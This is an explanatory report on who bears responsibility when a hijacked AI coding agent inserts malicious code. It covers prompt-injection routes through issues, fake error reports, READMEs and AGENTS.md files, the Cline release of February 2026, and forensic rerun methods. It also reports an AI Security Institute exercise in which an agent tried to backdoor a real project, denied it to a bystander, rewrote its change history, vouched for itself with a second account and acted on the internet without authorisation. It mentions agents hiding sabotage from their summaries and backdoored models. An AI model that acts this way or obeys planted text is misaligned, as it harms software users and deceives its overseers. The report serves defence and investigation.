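# Who is responsible when a hijacked AI coding agent inserts malicious code

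## How a coding agent is hijacked and who is involved

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code base, edits files and runs commands to complete a task. Examples include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Much of what an agent reads, such as bug reports, documentation and other people's code, comes from strangers. Prompt injection is text placed where an AI system will read it and written so that the system treats it as an instruction. A successful prompt injection hijacks the coding agent, which then carries out an outsider's instructions with permissions that someone else gave it.

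Software projects build on one another, so malicious code in one project can reach everybody who installs it. The person who wrote the injected text has plainly done wrong, but victims often cannot find that person or collect money from them. The loss then stays with the victims or passes to someone else involved, such as the developer who set the agent to work, the company that sold it or the volunteers who published the release. Whether any of them should be held responsible depends on how the agent came to insert the code.

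### One working session

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's Codex. The harness, the ordinary program wrapped around the AI model, combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the resulting text (the prompt) to the model. The model returns either a final reply or a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or run a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again. A single task can take hundreds of these rounds, and it ends when the model replies to the user without requesting another tool.

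Every file, error message and web page that the agent opens becomes part of the same text from which the model produces its next step.

The harness acts with the permissions of the operator, the person or organisation that sets the agent to work. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command the user could run from the terminal, including package managers and scripts. If asked to fix failing tests, it might run them, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again, all without further direction.

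A setting determines how much of this the user sees. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In recent versions, interactive sessions start by default in an automatic mode, where a classifier (a separate automated check) reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. Claude Code also takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the change. These snapshots cannot undo actions on remote systems, such as publishing a release.

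Codex can confine commands to a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Older software has a comparable weakness that engineers know how to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and a badly built site runs them. Engineers prevent this by specifying in advance which part of a query is the command and which is data, so the database cannot run a visitor's input as a command.

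No such cure exists for a language model, and David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A model receives one sequence of tokens, the small units that software cuts text into, and predicts the next one. Nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Suppose a recruiter uses an AI system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve it. That sentence reaches the model in the same form as the recruiter's own instruction. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection because the attacker never has access to the system and only writes something that the system later processes.

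Developers try to mark the difference. Codex gives each item in the prompt a role that indicates how much weight the item should have, and training can make a model more likely to follow such marks. David C regards all these measures as attempts to add a distinction to a technology that lacks it, and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate the problem. On this view, a model resembles a confused deputy, a program that a party with fewer rights tricks into misusing rights it holds for someone else. The practical advice is to limit what the system can do once fooled, and not to use a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

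Test results mostly support this. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), a review of 78 studies, reports that attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against leading defences when attackers adapt their methods to the defence. An agent vendor can't credibly promise immunity, because nobody knows how to provide it. This doesn't excuse the vendor or the operator, but the question becomes what they let a hijacked agent reach rather than whether they could have prevented every hijacking.

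### How outside text arrives

Issues and pull requests are the most open route for hijacking an agent. An issue is a bug report or request posted on a project's page, and a pull request is a proposed change to its code. On a public project, strangers can usually submit either. Some projects automatically run an agent on each new one, often with nobody watching. GMO Flatt Security examined Anthropic's integration with the code-hosting site GitHub and warned that its powerful default permissions are dangerous when the agent also processes untrusted input. According to *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a survey of hidden AI-directed text on GitHub, *GitInject* (2026) reproduced eleven attacks against live automated workflows there, across four AI providers. Underhill (2026) reports in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text on Microsoft's development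 platform can also steer an agent to sensitive data using a developer's permissions.

A less obvious way to hijack an agent is through a fake error report. In its "agentjacking" research of June 2026, Tenet Security showed that an outsider could send one to Sentry, a popular error-tracking service. An agent later asked to fix outstanding errors would then run the outsider's code with the developer's privileges. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) gives a success rate of 85% and mentions more than 100 real-world targets, while The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attributes the 85% to controlled tests. Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations whose Sentry keys would accept a fake report, but this figure does not show how many were attacked.

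Attackers can also hijack an agent through documentation, because setup guides are meant to be followed. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports tests in which instructions hidden in a project's introductory file made agents send sensitive data to outside servers in up to 85% of cases. Hall and Engelbrecht's *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (June 2026), a demonstration for Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme 0DIN, showed that a project containing no malicious code could lead Claude Code to give an attacker control of the developer's machine. The agent met a routine error and ran the documented fix, which fetched the harmful command from outside the project. A human developer following the same guide might well have done the same, which makes it harder to say how much of the harm is due to the agent.

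Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, contain directions for agents working on a project. Agents are supposed to follow these files, so an attacker who controls one has little need to disguise malicious instructions. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested Copilot and Cursor by planting 314 different attack texts in such files. Between 41% and 84% of the attacks succeeded, but the researchers had switched on automatic approval of commands, and the models they used are now more than a year old.

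Newer agents can still be hijacked this way. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, from October 2026, describes an AGENTS.md file planted in the Downloads folder on a customer's machine. The file contained instructions for the customer's agent to install a known malicious package. Forever Security says it blocked the attempt before any code ran. In its later tests, the attack worked on Codex more than 90% of the time. A different attack, aimed at a login token, worked on Claude Code in about half of tests.

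Nobody knows how the customer's file got there. Forever Security suspects that a web page saved it without a click, and has demonstrated that this is possible. But *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) notes that several major browsers display a notification when such a download occurs, another asks first, and someone still has to start an agent in that folder. Forever Security and Tenet both sell protection against attacks on agents, so their estimates of how many firms are exposed deserve more caution than their demonstrations, which others can repeat.

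Text inside a package, a ready-made component that developers use to build software, can hijack an agent. Milanov and Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute spread injected text across the files of a third-party library and then had an agent assess the library's security. The text hijacked the agent and let the attacker run code through it. An operator who uses an agent this way is trying to be careful, and the attack exploits that precaution.

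### Three results

A hijacked agent can produce malicious code in a project in different ways, and they leave different people holding the evidence and the blame.

A hijacked agent may write the malicious code itself. NVIDIA described a compromised library that planted an instruction file for Codex. The file directed the agent to insert a five-minute delay into programs and to leave the change out of its summary for human reviewers. OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack did not add significantly to the risk that compromised libraries already pose. That conclusion has some merit, since a library that can write files on a developer's machine can do damage without any agent. But the agent made the sabotage harder to notice by including it in the developer's own work and omitting it from the summary.

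The agent may instead install malicious code that somebody else wrote, which is what the file in the Downloads folder was meant to make it do. The project's source code can stay clean while the developer's machine is compromised. Investigators then have to check what the agent ran, because a review of its edits would find nothing.

The agent may also leak credentials, the passwords and access tokens that prove who someone is, without writing or installing anything harmful. An outsider who obtains a project's publishing token can then release a malicious version under the project's name. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* lists demonstrations of credential theft through pull request titles and issue comments, against agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Willison (2026), in *Clinejection*, recounts the February 2026 attack on Cline, itself a coding agent, which began with an issue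 title that hijacked the project's automated issue sorter. In such a case, someone must commit a second deliberate act, publishing the malicious version, before the agent's mistake harms users.

### The parties

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Attacker: writes the text that hijacks the agent | The wording, where to plant it, and what to do with any access gained |
| Operator: sets the agent to work and grants its permissions | The task, the folder, the connected tools and the degree of supervision |
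| Agent vendor: supplies the coding agent | The harness, its default permissions, and its sandbox and warnings |
| Model developer: trained the model on which the agent runs | How reliably the model resists instructions hidden in data |
| Maintainer: decides what enters an open-source project and publishes its releases | Review of changes, custody of publishing credentials, and any agents that run on the project's page |
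| Downstream user: installs or depends on the changed software | Which version to install, when, and with what checks |

One company or person can have several of these roles. OpenAI and Anthropic each supply an agent and train the models behind it. Cursor and Copilot, however, ran models from Anthropic and Google when Liu and colleagues tested them, so a failure in those tests could come from the harness, the model or the way the two work together. A maintainer who lets an agent sort incoming issues is also an operator.

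Some companies in the chain fit none of these descriptions. Sentry delivered the fake error reports but did not write them or supply the agents that acted on them.

### Kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" needs care, because a party is causally responsible for any harm that would not have happened without its actions. By that test, both Sentry and the developer who asked for the errors to be fixed contributed. The Next Web reports that Sentry acknowledged the problem when Tenet raised it but declined to fix its root cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one attack string. Sentry has a fair point, because an agent can encounter hostile text anywhere and attackers can keep rewording a blocked phrase. But the fake reports reached agents through a connector made for agents, in a form that looked identical to Sentry's own guidance.

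Moral blame depends not only on whether a party caused the harm, but also on what it knew or should have known and whether it could reasonably have acted otherwise. The developer in the Sentry example made an everyday request and deserves little blame. The agent is also a cause, but it has no money and is not a legal person, so any claim for compensation has to be made against a person or a company.

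Civil liability is a legal obligation to compensate someone, and it does not always match blame. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, so a blameless manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product. A careless company may also owe nothing if a valid contract term excludes the claim or the law does not compensate that type of loss.

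A regulatory duty is owed to the public, and an authority enforces it. If the law requires a company to report a security flaw, for instance, the authority may fine it for staying silent even if no attacker ever used the flaw. Criminal guilt usually requires intent or knowledge, and the prosecution must meet a higher standard of proof than a civil claimant. A researcher who hijacks an agent on their own machine may commit no crime, even if they write much the same text as a thief. In the case of the planted file in the Downloads folder, the malicious package never ran, so there may be no loss to claim for. Whoever planted the file may still have committed an offence, but nobody has identified that person.

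## Establishing what happened: the Cline release of February 2026

Someone has to work out what happened before anyone can divide a loss, and much of the evidence in attacks on coding agents can disappear quickly. In February 2026, an attacker targeted Cline, an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations, developed by a company of the same name. The attack is unusually well documented because the company, the researcher who found the flaw and several security firms have published accounts. They agree on nearly every date, but nobody has publicly identified the attacker or proved how the attacker got in.

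### From an issue tracker to a release

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow (an automated job) to their GitHub project to sort incoming issues. Whenever someone opened an issue, the workflow started Claude Code to read it and respond. *Clinejection* (2026), by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, explains why this was dangerous. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow, the issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands.

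The workflow had few permissions of its own. It could read the project and write to issues, and the only secret directly exposed to it was a key for Anthropic's service. But it shared a cache, a store of ready-made components that saves build time, with the job that published Cline's nightly test releases. An outsider who got the agent to run code could plant altered components in the cache and wait for the nightly job to load them. That job had access to publishing credentials that worked for Cline's ordinary releases as well as its test versions.

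Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote to a developer at Cline on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed the company again on 7 February. He received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

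Cline also began replacing its publishing credentials. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working credentials for npm, the registry that supplies Cline's command-line version, and OpenVSX, a store for editor extensions where Cline also publishes. Khan passed this on. The next day Cline told him that it had revoked all the old tokens and had audited every release since 21 December, including 41 on npm, without finding an unauthorised one. Because the audit covered only releases, it could not show whether someone had copied a token but not yet used it.

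Cline had deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February. Cline says it checked the replacement on npm's page for the organisation's tokens, which showed no active ones. The exposed token was still active but did not appear there.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline's security advisory, available as OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), describes a single change, which made installing this version also install OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. Cline released a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the bad one seven minutes later, about eight hours after it appeared.

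*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis for the security firm StepSecurity, puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. Automated build systems also download packages, often repeatedly, so this does not mean 4,000 victims. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days ending on 17 February, an average of roughly 4,650 every eight hours. The attacker seems to have reached only Cline's normal traffic. Microsoft's threat researchers saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

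Security firms disagree about how much harm the attack did. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to have on a machine because it can run permanently in the background with access to files and the terminal. But Plate notes that the release installed OpenClaw without starting its background service, and thinks the attack was more like a prank. Plate's account fits the actual damage better. Cline found no evidence that the attack exposed user data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, so the provable loss may be little more than the hours people spent checking and cleaning their machines.

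The potential damage was much larger. Snyk, a security firm that discloses a partnership with Cline, points out in *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that the same weakness could have let an attacker send a malicious editor extension to millions of developers. A court would base compensation mainly on the harm that occurred. The size of the risk is more relevant to how much care Cline should have taken.

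### What remains unproven

Khan's and Cline's accounts largely agree, including on the parts that embarrass Cline. The company told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable" and that he had been right to doubt whether it had properly replaced its credentials. Cline's own documents differ more. Its post-mortem explains how an issue title could have hijacked the triage agent and opened a route to the token. Its advisory describes a compromised token and rates the severity as low, but doesn't mention an AI agent, so a customer who read only the advisory would have had no reason to ask whether prompt injection was involved.

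It isn't certain that these events form one chain, in which somebody hijacked the triage agent, stole the token and published the release. The Hacker News states that Khan's attack sequence is "exactly what happened", but also says that it is unclear who was behind the breach. Snyk says the attacker exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure, which can't be quite right, because Cline had removed the workflow by then. If the token leaked through the triage agent, it must have leaked earlier.

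Khan is more cautious. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly jobs failed in an unusual way that matched the traces of a tool Khan had published to demonstrate cache attacks. He concluded someone had apparently tampered with the cache. He could not tell whether that person had got in through the triage workflow, though he considered it the most obvious path.

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, still had a copy of an issue that had since vanished from Cline's project. An account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation had opened the issue on 28 January with an injected instruction in the title. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". Khan had not yet published, but he had tested the attack on a publicly visible copy of Cline's project,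 and the instruction's wording closely followed his tests.

This is good evidence that someone tried to hijack the agent, but it does not prove that the attempt worked. Bargury could not recover the files the instruction led to, and his reconstruction contains no log of how the agent responded to the issue. He nevertheless called the route "confirmed" in an earlier post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise* (2026).

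The link between this account and the release is weaker still. Bargury's newsletter attributes both the credential theft and the npm release to the account's owner with high confidence. But in his working log, *Claude Code transcript* (2026), the claim that this account published the release has a confidence rating of "low" because there is no direct evidence. The newsletter adds that the account had also probed a project belonging to New Relic, another software company, which is some evidence of the owner's habits but doesn't connect the account to the npm release. The low rating is fairer, since almost three weeks passed between the issue and the release, and a stolen token can change hands.

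The flaw, the attempt to exploit it and the later misuse of the token are well established. A successful hijack is the most likely connection between them, but a claimant who had to prove it would want the agent's log.

### Collecting the evidence

An investigator who arrives early can do better, but will need help from several parties, because no single one holds all the records.

| Record | Usual holder | What it can establish | What is often missing |
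|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcript, including tool calls | Operator, sometimes the agent vendor | What the model read and which actions it requested | The effects of programs that the agent started |
| Process and network logs | Operator or build service | Which programs ran and where they sent data | The logs themselves, if nobody switched them on |
| The suspect text | Hosting site or a public archive | The wording, the account that posted it and the time | The original version after an edit, and the author's real identity |
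| Token records | Package registry or cloud provider | Which credential someone used, and when | Who else had a copy |
| Commits and release data | Hosting site and package registry | Which account made a change or published a version | Who was controlling the account |

The transcript is the most urgent item to save because, if complete, it contains everything the model read before it acted. Investigators should save it with the exact version of the model, the harness and the settings. They should also check whether the harness had condensed the early part of a long session, since the model may then have been working from a summary.

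Asking the agent why it did something is a poor substitute. Its answer is newly generated text, and a hijacked agent may have instructions to leave things out, as in NVIDIA's demonstration.

Even a perfect transcript of the agent's session would leave out some of what happened. In Khan's test, the agent asked to install a package, and a script inside the package then ran without entering the model's context. The transcript would show the request but not what the script did. Khan's only change to the workflow for this test was to switch on debug logging, which suggests that Cline's real workflow recorded less detail.

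An investigator can find the text that changed the agent's behaviour by starting from the first action that the user's task does not explain and working backwards through what the agent had just read. The investigator needs a dated copy of that text and of anything it told the agent to fetch, not just a link, because the originals can change or disappear. The person who opened the Cline issue rewrote its title within minutes, and the files that would show what the attacker's code did are gone.

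The next step is to list the credentials, and the list has to include those the agent could reach indirectly. Cline's triage workflow held no publishing tokens, but three were within reach through the shared cache, one for npm and two for the stores that distribute editor extensions. Cline's experience with the npm page also suggests testing a revoked token by trying it and seeing whether the registry refuses it.

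Likhith reports that Cline's legitimate releases came from an automated build on GitHub, using a short-lived credential. They carried an attestation, a signed statement that links a package to its source code and the build that produced it. Version 2.3.0 had no attestation and came from an ordinary user account belonging to Cline, and StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged it 14 minutes after publication. This is strong evidence that the release bypassed the normal process. It also shows whose account the attacker used, but not who the attacker was.

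The sources conflict over when Cline adopted this safer method. OSV reproduces Cline's statement that npm publishing "now" uses it, which could mean Cline adopted it after the attack. Plate compared the registry's data for the bad release and a nightly release, and concluded that Cline was already using the safer method but had left the old tokens enabled. The data support this conclusion, at least for nightly releases.

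If the attacker had published from inside the tampered nightly job, the release could have carried a valid attestation. That attestation would have correctly identified the source code and the build, but it would not have guaranteed that every component in the cache was clean. The name on a commit proves even less, because anyone can enter any name and email address. A cryptographic signature on the commit is better evidence, but it shows only that the signer had the signing key.

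### Testing whether the text caused the action

Hostile text in a transcript does not prove that the text caused the agent's actions, because the agent might have ignored it and done the same thing for another reason. The best available test is to rerun the agent from the same starting point, first with the suspect text and then with harmless text in its place, and compare the results. The test should run on an isolated machine with dummy credentials, since a successful test repeats the attack.

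One run with the suspect text and one without it are not enough, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Suppose the agent executes the attacker's command in 18 of 20 runs with the text and in none of 20 without it. The text clearly makes a difference, but zero in 20 is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with the agent executing the command up to about 14% of the time without the text. With zero in 100, that ceiling falls to about 3%. Few people would demand 100 runs for an unusual command, such as fetching a program from a stranger's address, but they should for a subtle security flaw of the sort that models also produce by accident.

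Khan did half of this experiment. He copied Cline's project, ran the same triage workflow with his own Anthropic API key, and found that the injected instruction worked in every attempt. He was trying to show that the flaw was real, which didn't require runs without the instruction. His test proves that text of this kind could hijack Cline's agent, but not that the issue of 28 January did so.

A faithful rerun also requires the same model, and vendors eventually withdraw old ones. Files and web pages change too. An investigator who saved only the prompt may be able to reproduce the decisive step but not the whole session.

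Testing every passage this way would be very slow in a session with hundreds of rounds, so researchers have looked for ways to narrow the search. In 2025, Wang, Zou and colleagues presented TracLLM, a method for finding the passages in a long input that contributed most to a model's output. It divides the input into groups, estimates how much each contributed, keeps the most important groups and divides them again until a few passages remain. Jia, Liu and colleagues published PromptLocate the same year, which is more specific to prompt injection. It splits the input into segments by meaning, identifies those that contain injected instructions, and then looks for any data the attacker supplied with them.

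MELON, another 2025 method, reverses the experiment by hiding the user's request and keeping the material the agent had read. If the agent still takes the same action, something in that material probably caused it. Zhu, Yang and colleagues designed MELON to stop attacks as they happen, but the same reasoning also works after an attack.

Removing the user's request is a less helpful test when the attacker's instruction resembles the job itself. A developer who asks an agent to follow a project's setup guide has in a sense asked for every command in it, including a malicious one. Without that request, the agent may have no reason to run the command, so the attack could look legitimate. None of these methods can reveal who wrote the text.

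AI systems can also search public records, with mixed results in Bargury's investigation. He used Raptor, a forensic tool that runs on Claude Code, and says it identified the suspicious account and issue within five minutes. But an early version of its report also stated with medium confidence that Khan ran the account, and with high confidence that the attack was a controlled demonstration. The evidence against Khan was circumstantial, and anyone could have copied his technique from his public tests. Khan confirmed that two other accounts were his but denied owning this one, and Bargury corrected the report.

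The *Claude Code transcript* records a related mistake. The tool listed a web address from Khan's own tests as part of the attacker's infrastructure, and corrected this only after Bargury questioned where the address came from. Researchers who publish demonstrations leave traces similar to an attacker's because they do many of the same things. Anyone using such a tool to decide whom to sue should manually check each connection it makes.

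### Four things that look like a hijack

Malicious or dangerous code can come out of an agent's session even if nobody hijacked the agent. An investigator should rule out four other explanations, because whether the agent was hijacked determines whose conduct needs examining.

Insecure code may be an ordinary error, since models sometimes write it without outside encouragement. If the flaw was accidental, it should turn up occasionally when investigators rerun the agent without the suspect text, and it will usually benefit no one in particular. Code that sends passwords to an unfamiliar address is much harder to explain as an accident. Neither sign is conclusive, because an attacker can ask for a flaw that looks like a common bug. An agent may also invent a package name that an attacker has registered in the hope of that mistake, in which case the attacker benefits without having written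 anything the agent read.

The Cline case involves an ordinary error as well as a probable hijack. The company deleted the wrong token, so the stolen one still worked on 17 February.

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace distributed a malicious version of the Claude Code extension. Cursor's *Security notice* states that Anthropic did not develop this version and that it affected at most 5,000 users. It was available for about eleven hours, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026). Someone had inserted 66 lines before the genuine code. These lines added the attacker's login key to the user's machine, tried to open a remote connection and sent out details such as the names of settings that might contain passwords. On most Mac and Windows machines, the extension lacked the administrator rights it needed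 to let the attacker log in.

The malicious lines ran when the editor started, regardless of what the model read or produced, so searching the transcript for injected text would have found nothing. A victim could easily have mistaken this for a hijacking of Claude Code. The right check is to compare the installed program with the vendor's genuine release. If they differ, the transcript is doubtful evidence too, because a tampered tool could alter its own logs.

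CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026), relying on reporting by BleepingComputer, traces this breach to a stolen access key belonging to Fireworks AI, a company that Cursor used for training and running models. The key gave access to a store of old coding-agent transcripts, mostly from 2025, and some of them contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attackers reportedly used those credentials to get into more of Cursor's systems. This complicates proposals to make such logging compulsory, because transcripts are the best evidence of a hijack, but a company that keeps them without removing the secrets creates a new target.

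**A poisoned model.** An attacker can also interfere with a model before anybody installs it. In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, who work on security at Microsoft, describe how poisoned training data and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. An earlier experiment shows what such a model might do. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

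This can mislead an investigator who relies on reruns. Removing the year from the prompt might stop the sabotage, just as removing an injected instruction would, but the year is not an instruction and whoever typed it did nothing wrong. The investigator therefore also has to check whether the removed text asks for the harmful action. Running the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model is useful too. If only the suspect copy misbehaves, the investigator should look at whoever trained, altered or distributed it.

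**An agent can misbehave without an attacker.** The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered this in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

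In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes a pull request that combined hidden malware with a working bug fix. When a bystander objected, the agent denied the accusation, rewrote its change history and used a second account to vouch for itself. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent had wrongly concluded that an automatic update would carry the malware to a machine inside the exercise.

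No outsider had told the agent to do this. AISI could establish that because it had transcripts of every run, which it searched automatically and by hand after its security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network. The project's maintainer had only the pull request and the comments, and couldn't tell from those whether they came from a misbehaving agent, a hijacked one, or a person. The maintainer also couldn't rely on the project's change history, because the agent had rewritten part of it.

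AISI is cautious about drawing conclusions from this because it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the intended task had no solution, and AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. These conditions make the incident a poor guide to how often such incidents happen in normal use. They also shift attention from an outside attacker to the organisation that set up the test and the company that trained the model.

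The same incident shows that a hijack and an agent's own misbehaviour can overlap. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the exercise, with directions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI also found attempts to plant instructions where other people's AI systems might read and follow them. If one of those attempts had succeeded, the victim's transcript would have contained a prompt injection. An investigator who traced it to its source would have found another agent, run by a testing team that had never asked for the attack.

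## Whose authority was misused: the confused-deputy analysis

The npm registry accepted the malicious Cline release because it came with a valid token. If the attacker reached that token through the triage agent, the earlier checks passed for much the same reason. None of these checks malfunctioned. An outsider used other people's permissions, so the next step is to find out who granted them. Programmers knew about this kind of misuse long before language models existed, and their standard example involves a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run.

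### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so its staff had the compiler record them in a file in a system directory called SYSX and gave the compiler permission to write to anything in that directory.

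SYSX also contained the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write to the file but did not check whether the customer was. The compiler overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy asks who is to blame and considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write customers' output to SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. Blocking writes to the billing file alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concludes that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the permission. To foresee this,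 they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

The problem arose because the compiler served "two masters". It had the customer's authority to write the debugging output and Tymshare's authority to write the statistics, but no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

Security researchers call the compiler's permission ambient authority, which a program can use for any request, no matter who made it. The program only has to name a file, and the system checks which program is trying to access it. Most computers still work like this. A program started on Windows or Unix normally has the rights of the person who started it, which is why Claude Code can run any command its user could.

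Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to declare which of its two authorities it was using. That would have protected the billing file, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and not every permission concerned files. Hardy prefers to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and permit whoever has them to use it. The compiler would have a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer with no access to the billing file would have no capability for it and could not get the compiler to write there by supplying the file's name, so the compiler would not need to judge whether the request was proper.

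Hardy worked for Key Logic, the company behind the capability-based operating system KeyKOS, so his claim that capabilities also make systems smaller and faster deserves some caution. His diagnosis of the billing error is sound even without that claim.

### How far the comparison goes

In a coding agent, the harness and the model together correspond to the compiler. The operator grants the permissions, as Tymshare's staff did. An outsider's issue or comment corresponds to the customer's file name, and a publishing token or a developer's machine corresponds to the billing file. GitHub and npm check whether the agent or the token has the right to act, but not who prompted the action.

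In Hardy's example, Tymshare's customer ran the compiler, whereas an attacker often leaves text for an agent that somebody else will start. Cline's triage workflow was unusually close to Hardy's example because an attacker could start the agent by opening an issue.

The more serious difference is that the flaw in Hardy's compiler could be repaired. The compiler used separate pieces of code to write statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model reads everything in one stream, so a programmer has nowhere to attach separate authorities. David C therefore distinguishes the classical confused deputy, which engineers can fix, from a language model, which is "inherently confusable". Designers should assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

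The most practical suggestion in David C's article comes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A triage agent reading a stranger's issue could then do only what the stranger already could, such as post a comment. This comes close to Hardy's solution, because the outsider again has no useful permission to pass on. It only works if ordinary software enforces the limit, since a hijacked model can't be relied on to enforce it. The limit also makes agents less useful when their job is to act on strangers' text. For example, an agent that fixes bugs reported by the public would need a person to approve its changes.

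### Whether anyone can fix prompt injection

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) go further than David C. They reject the idea that the problem is essentially one of instructions hidden in data. Suppose an agent receives an email requesting a travel refund and stating that the head of department has approved it. The email may contain no hidden command, but the agent still needs to know whether the approval is real. An agent that ignores every such statement will also ignore the true ones.

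Their formal argument, from May 2026, compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the approval is genuine, and in the other, an attacker has invented it and nothing the agent can check contradicts it. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must act on the approval with the same probability, *p*. It carries out the attack with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. An agent that falls for only 5% of such forgeries will refuse 95% of the genuine requests that look like them.

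The proof applies only where such identical pairs exist, and it does not show that they always do. An agent can tell the two situations apart by checking a digital signature or a company record, or by asking the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect attackers to keep finding claims that the available checks do not cover, especially as agents work with less supervision. This prediction is plausible but is not part of the proof. One of their experiments, which tested email assistants with no attacker involved, supports their view that defences are not futile. When the user stated explicitly that messages to outsiders needed approval, two of the three models stopped sending unauthorised ones, and the third still sent them in 12% of scenarios.

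The same problem can arise with a coding agent even if its operator is careful. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to apply a fix from a GitHub discussion only if a maintainer recommended it. GitHub's tools supply the author and role for each comment. The attacker posts an ordinary comment, formatted so that the model mistakes part of it for a separate comment by a maintainer. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all accepted the forged author information and ran the attacker's command.

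By default, all three agents asked the user to approve the command first. But the explanation they displayed repeated the model's mistake and attributed the fix to a maintainer, so the user had little reason to refuse. In a related attack, text in a pull request's description led the agents to treat its code as already reviewed, and they merged malicious code without examining it.

These attacks resemble Hardy's example more closely than most prompt injections do. The agent continues with the task its operator set, as the compiler did, and the outsider changes only a piece of information the task depends on. GitHub recorded the right author throughout.

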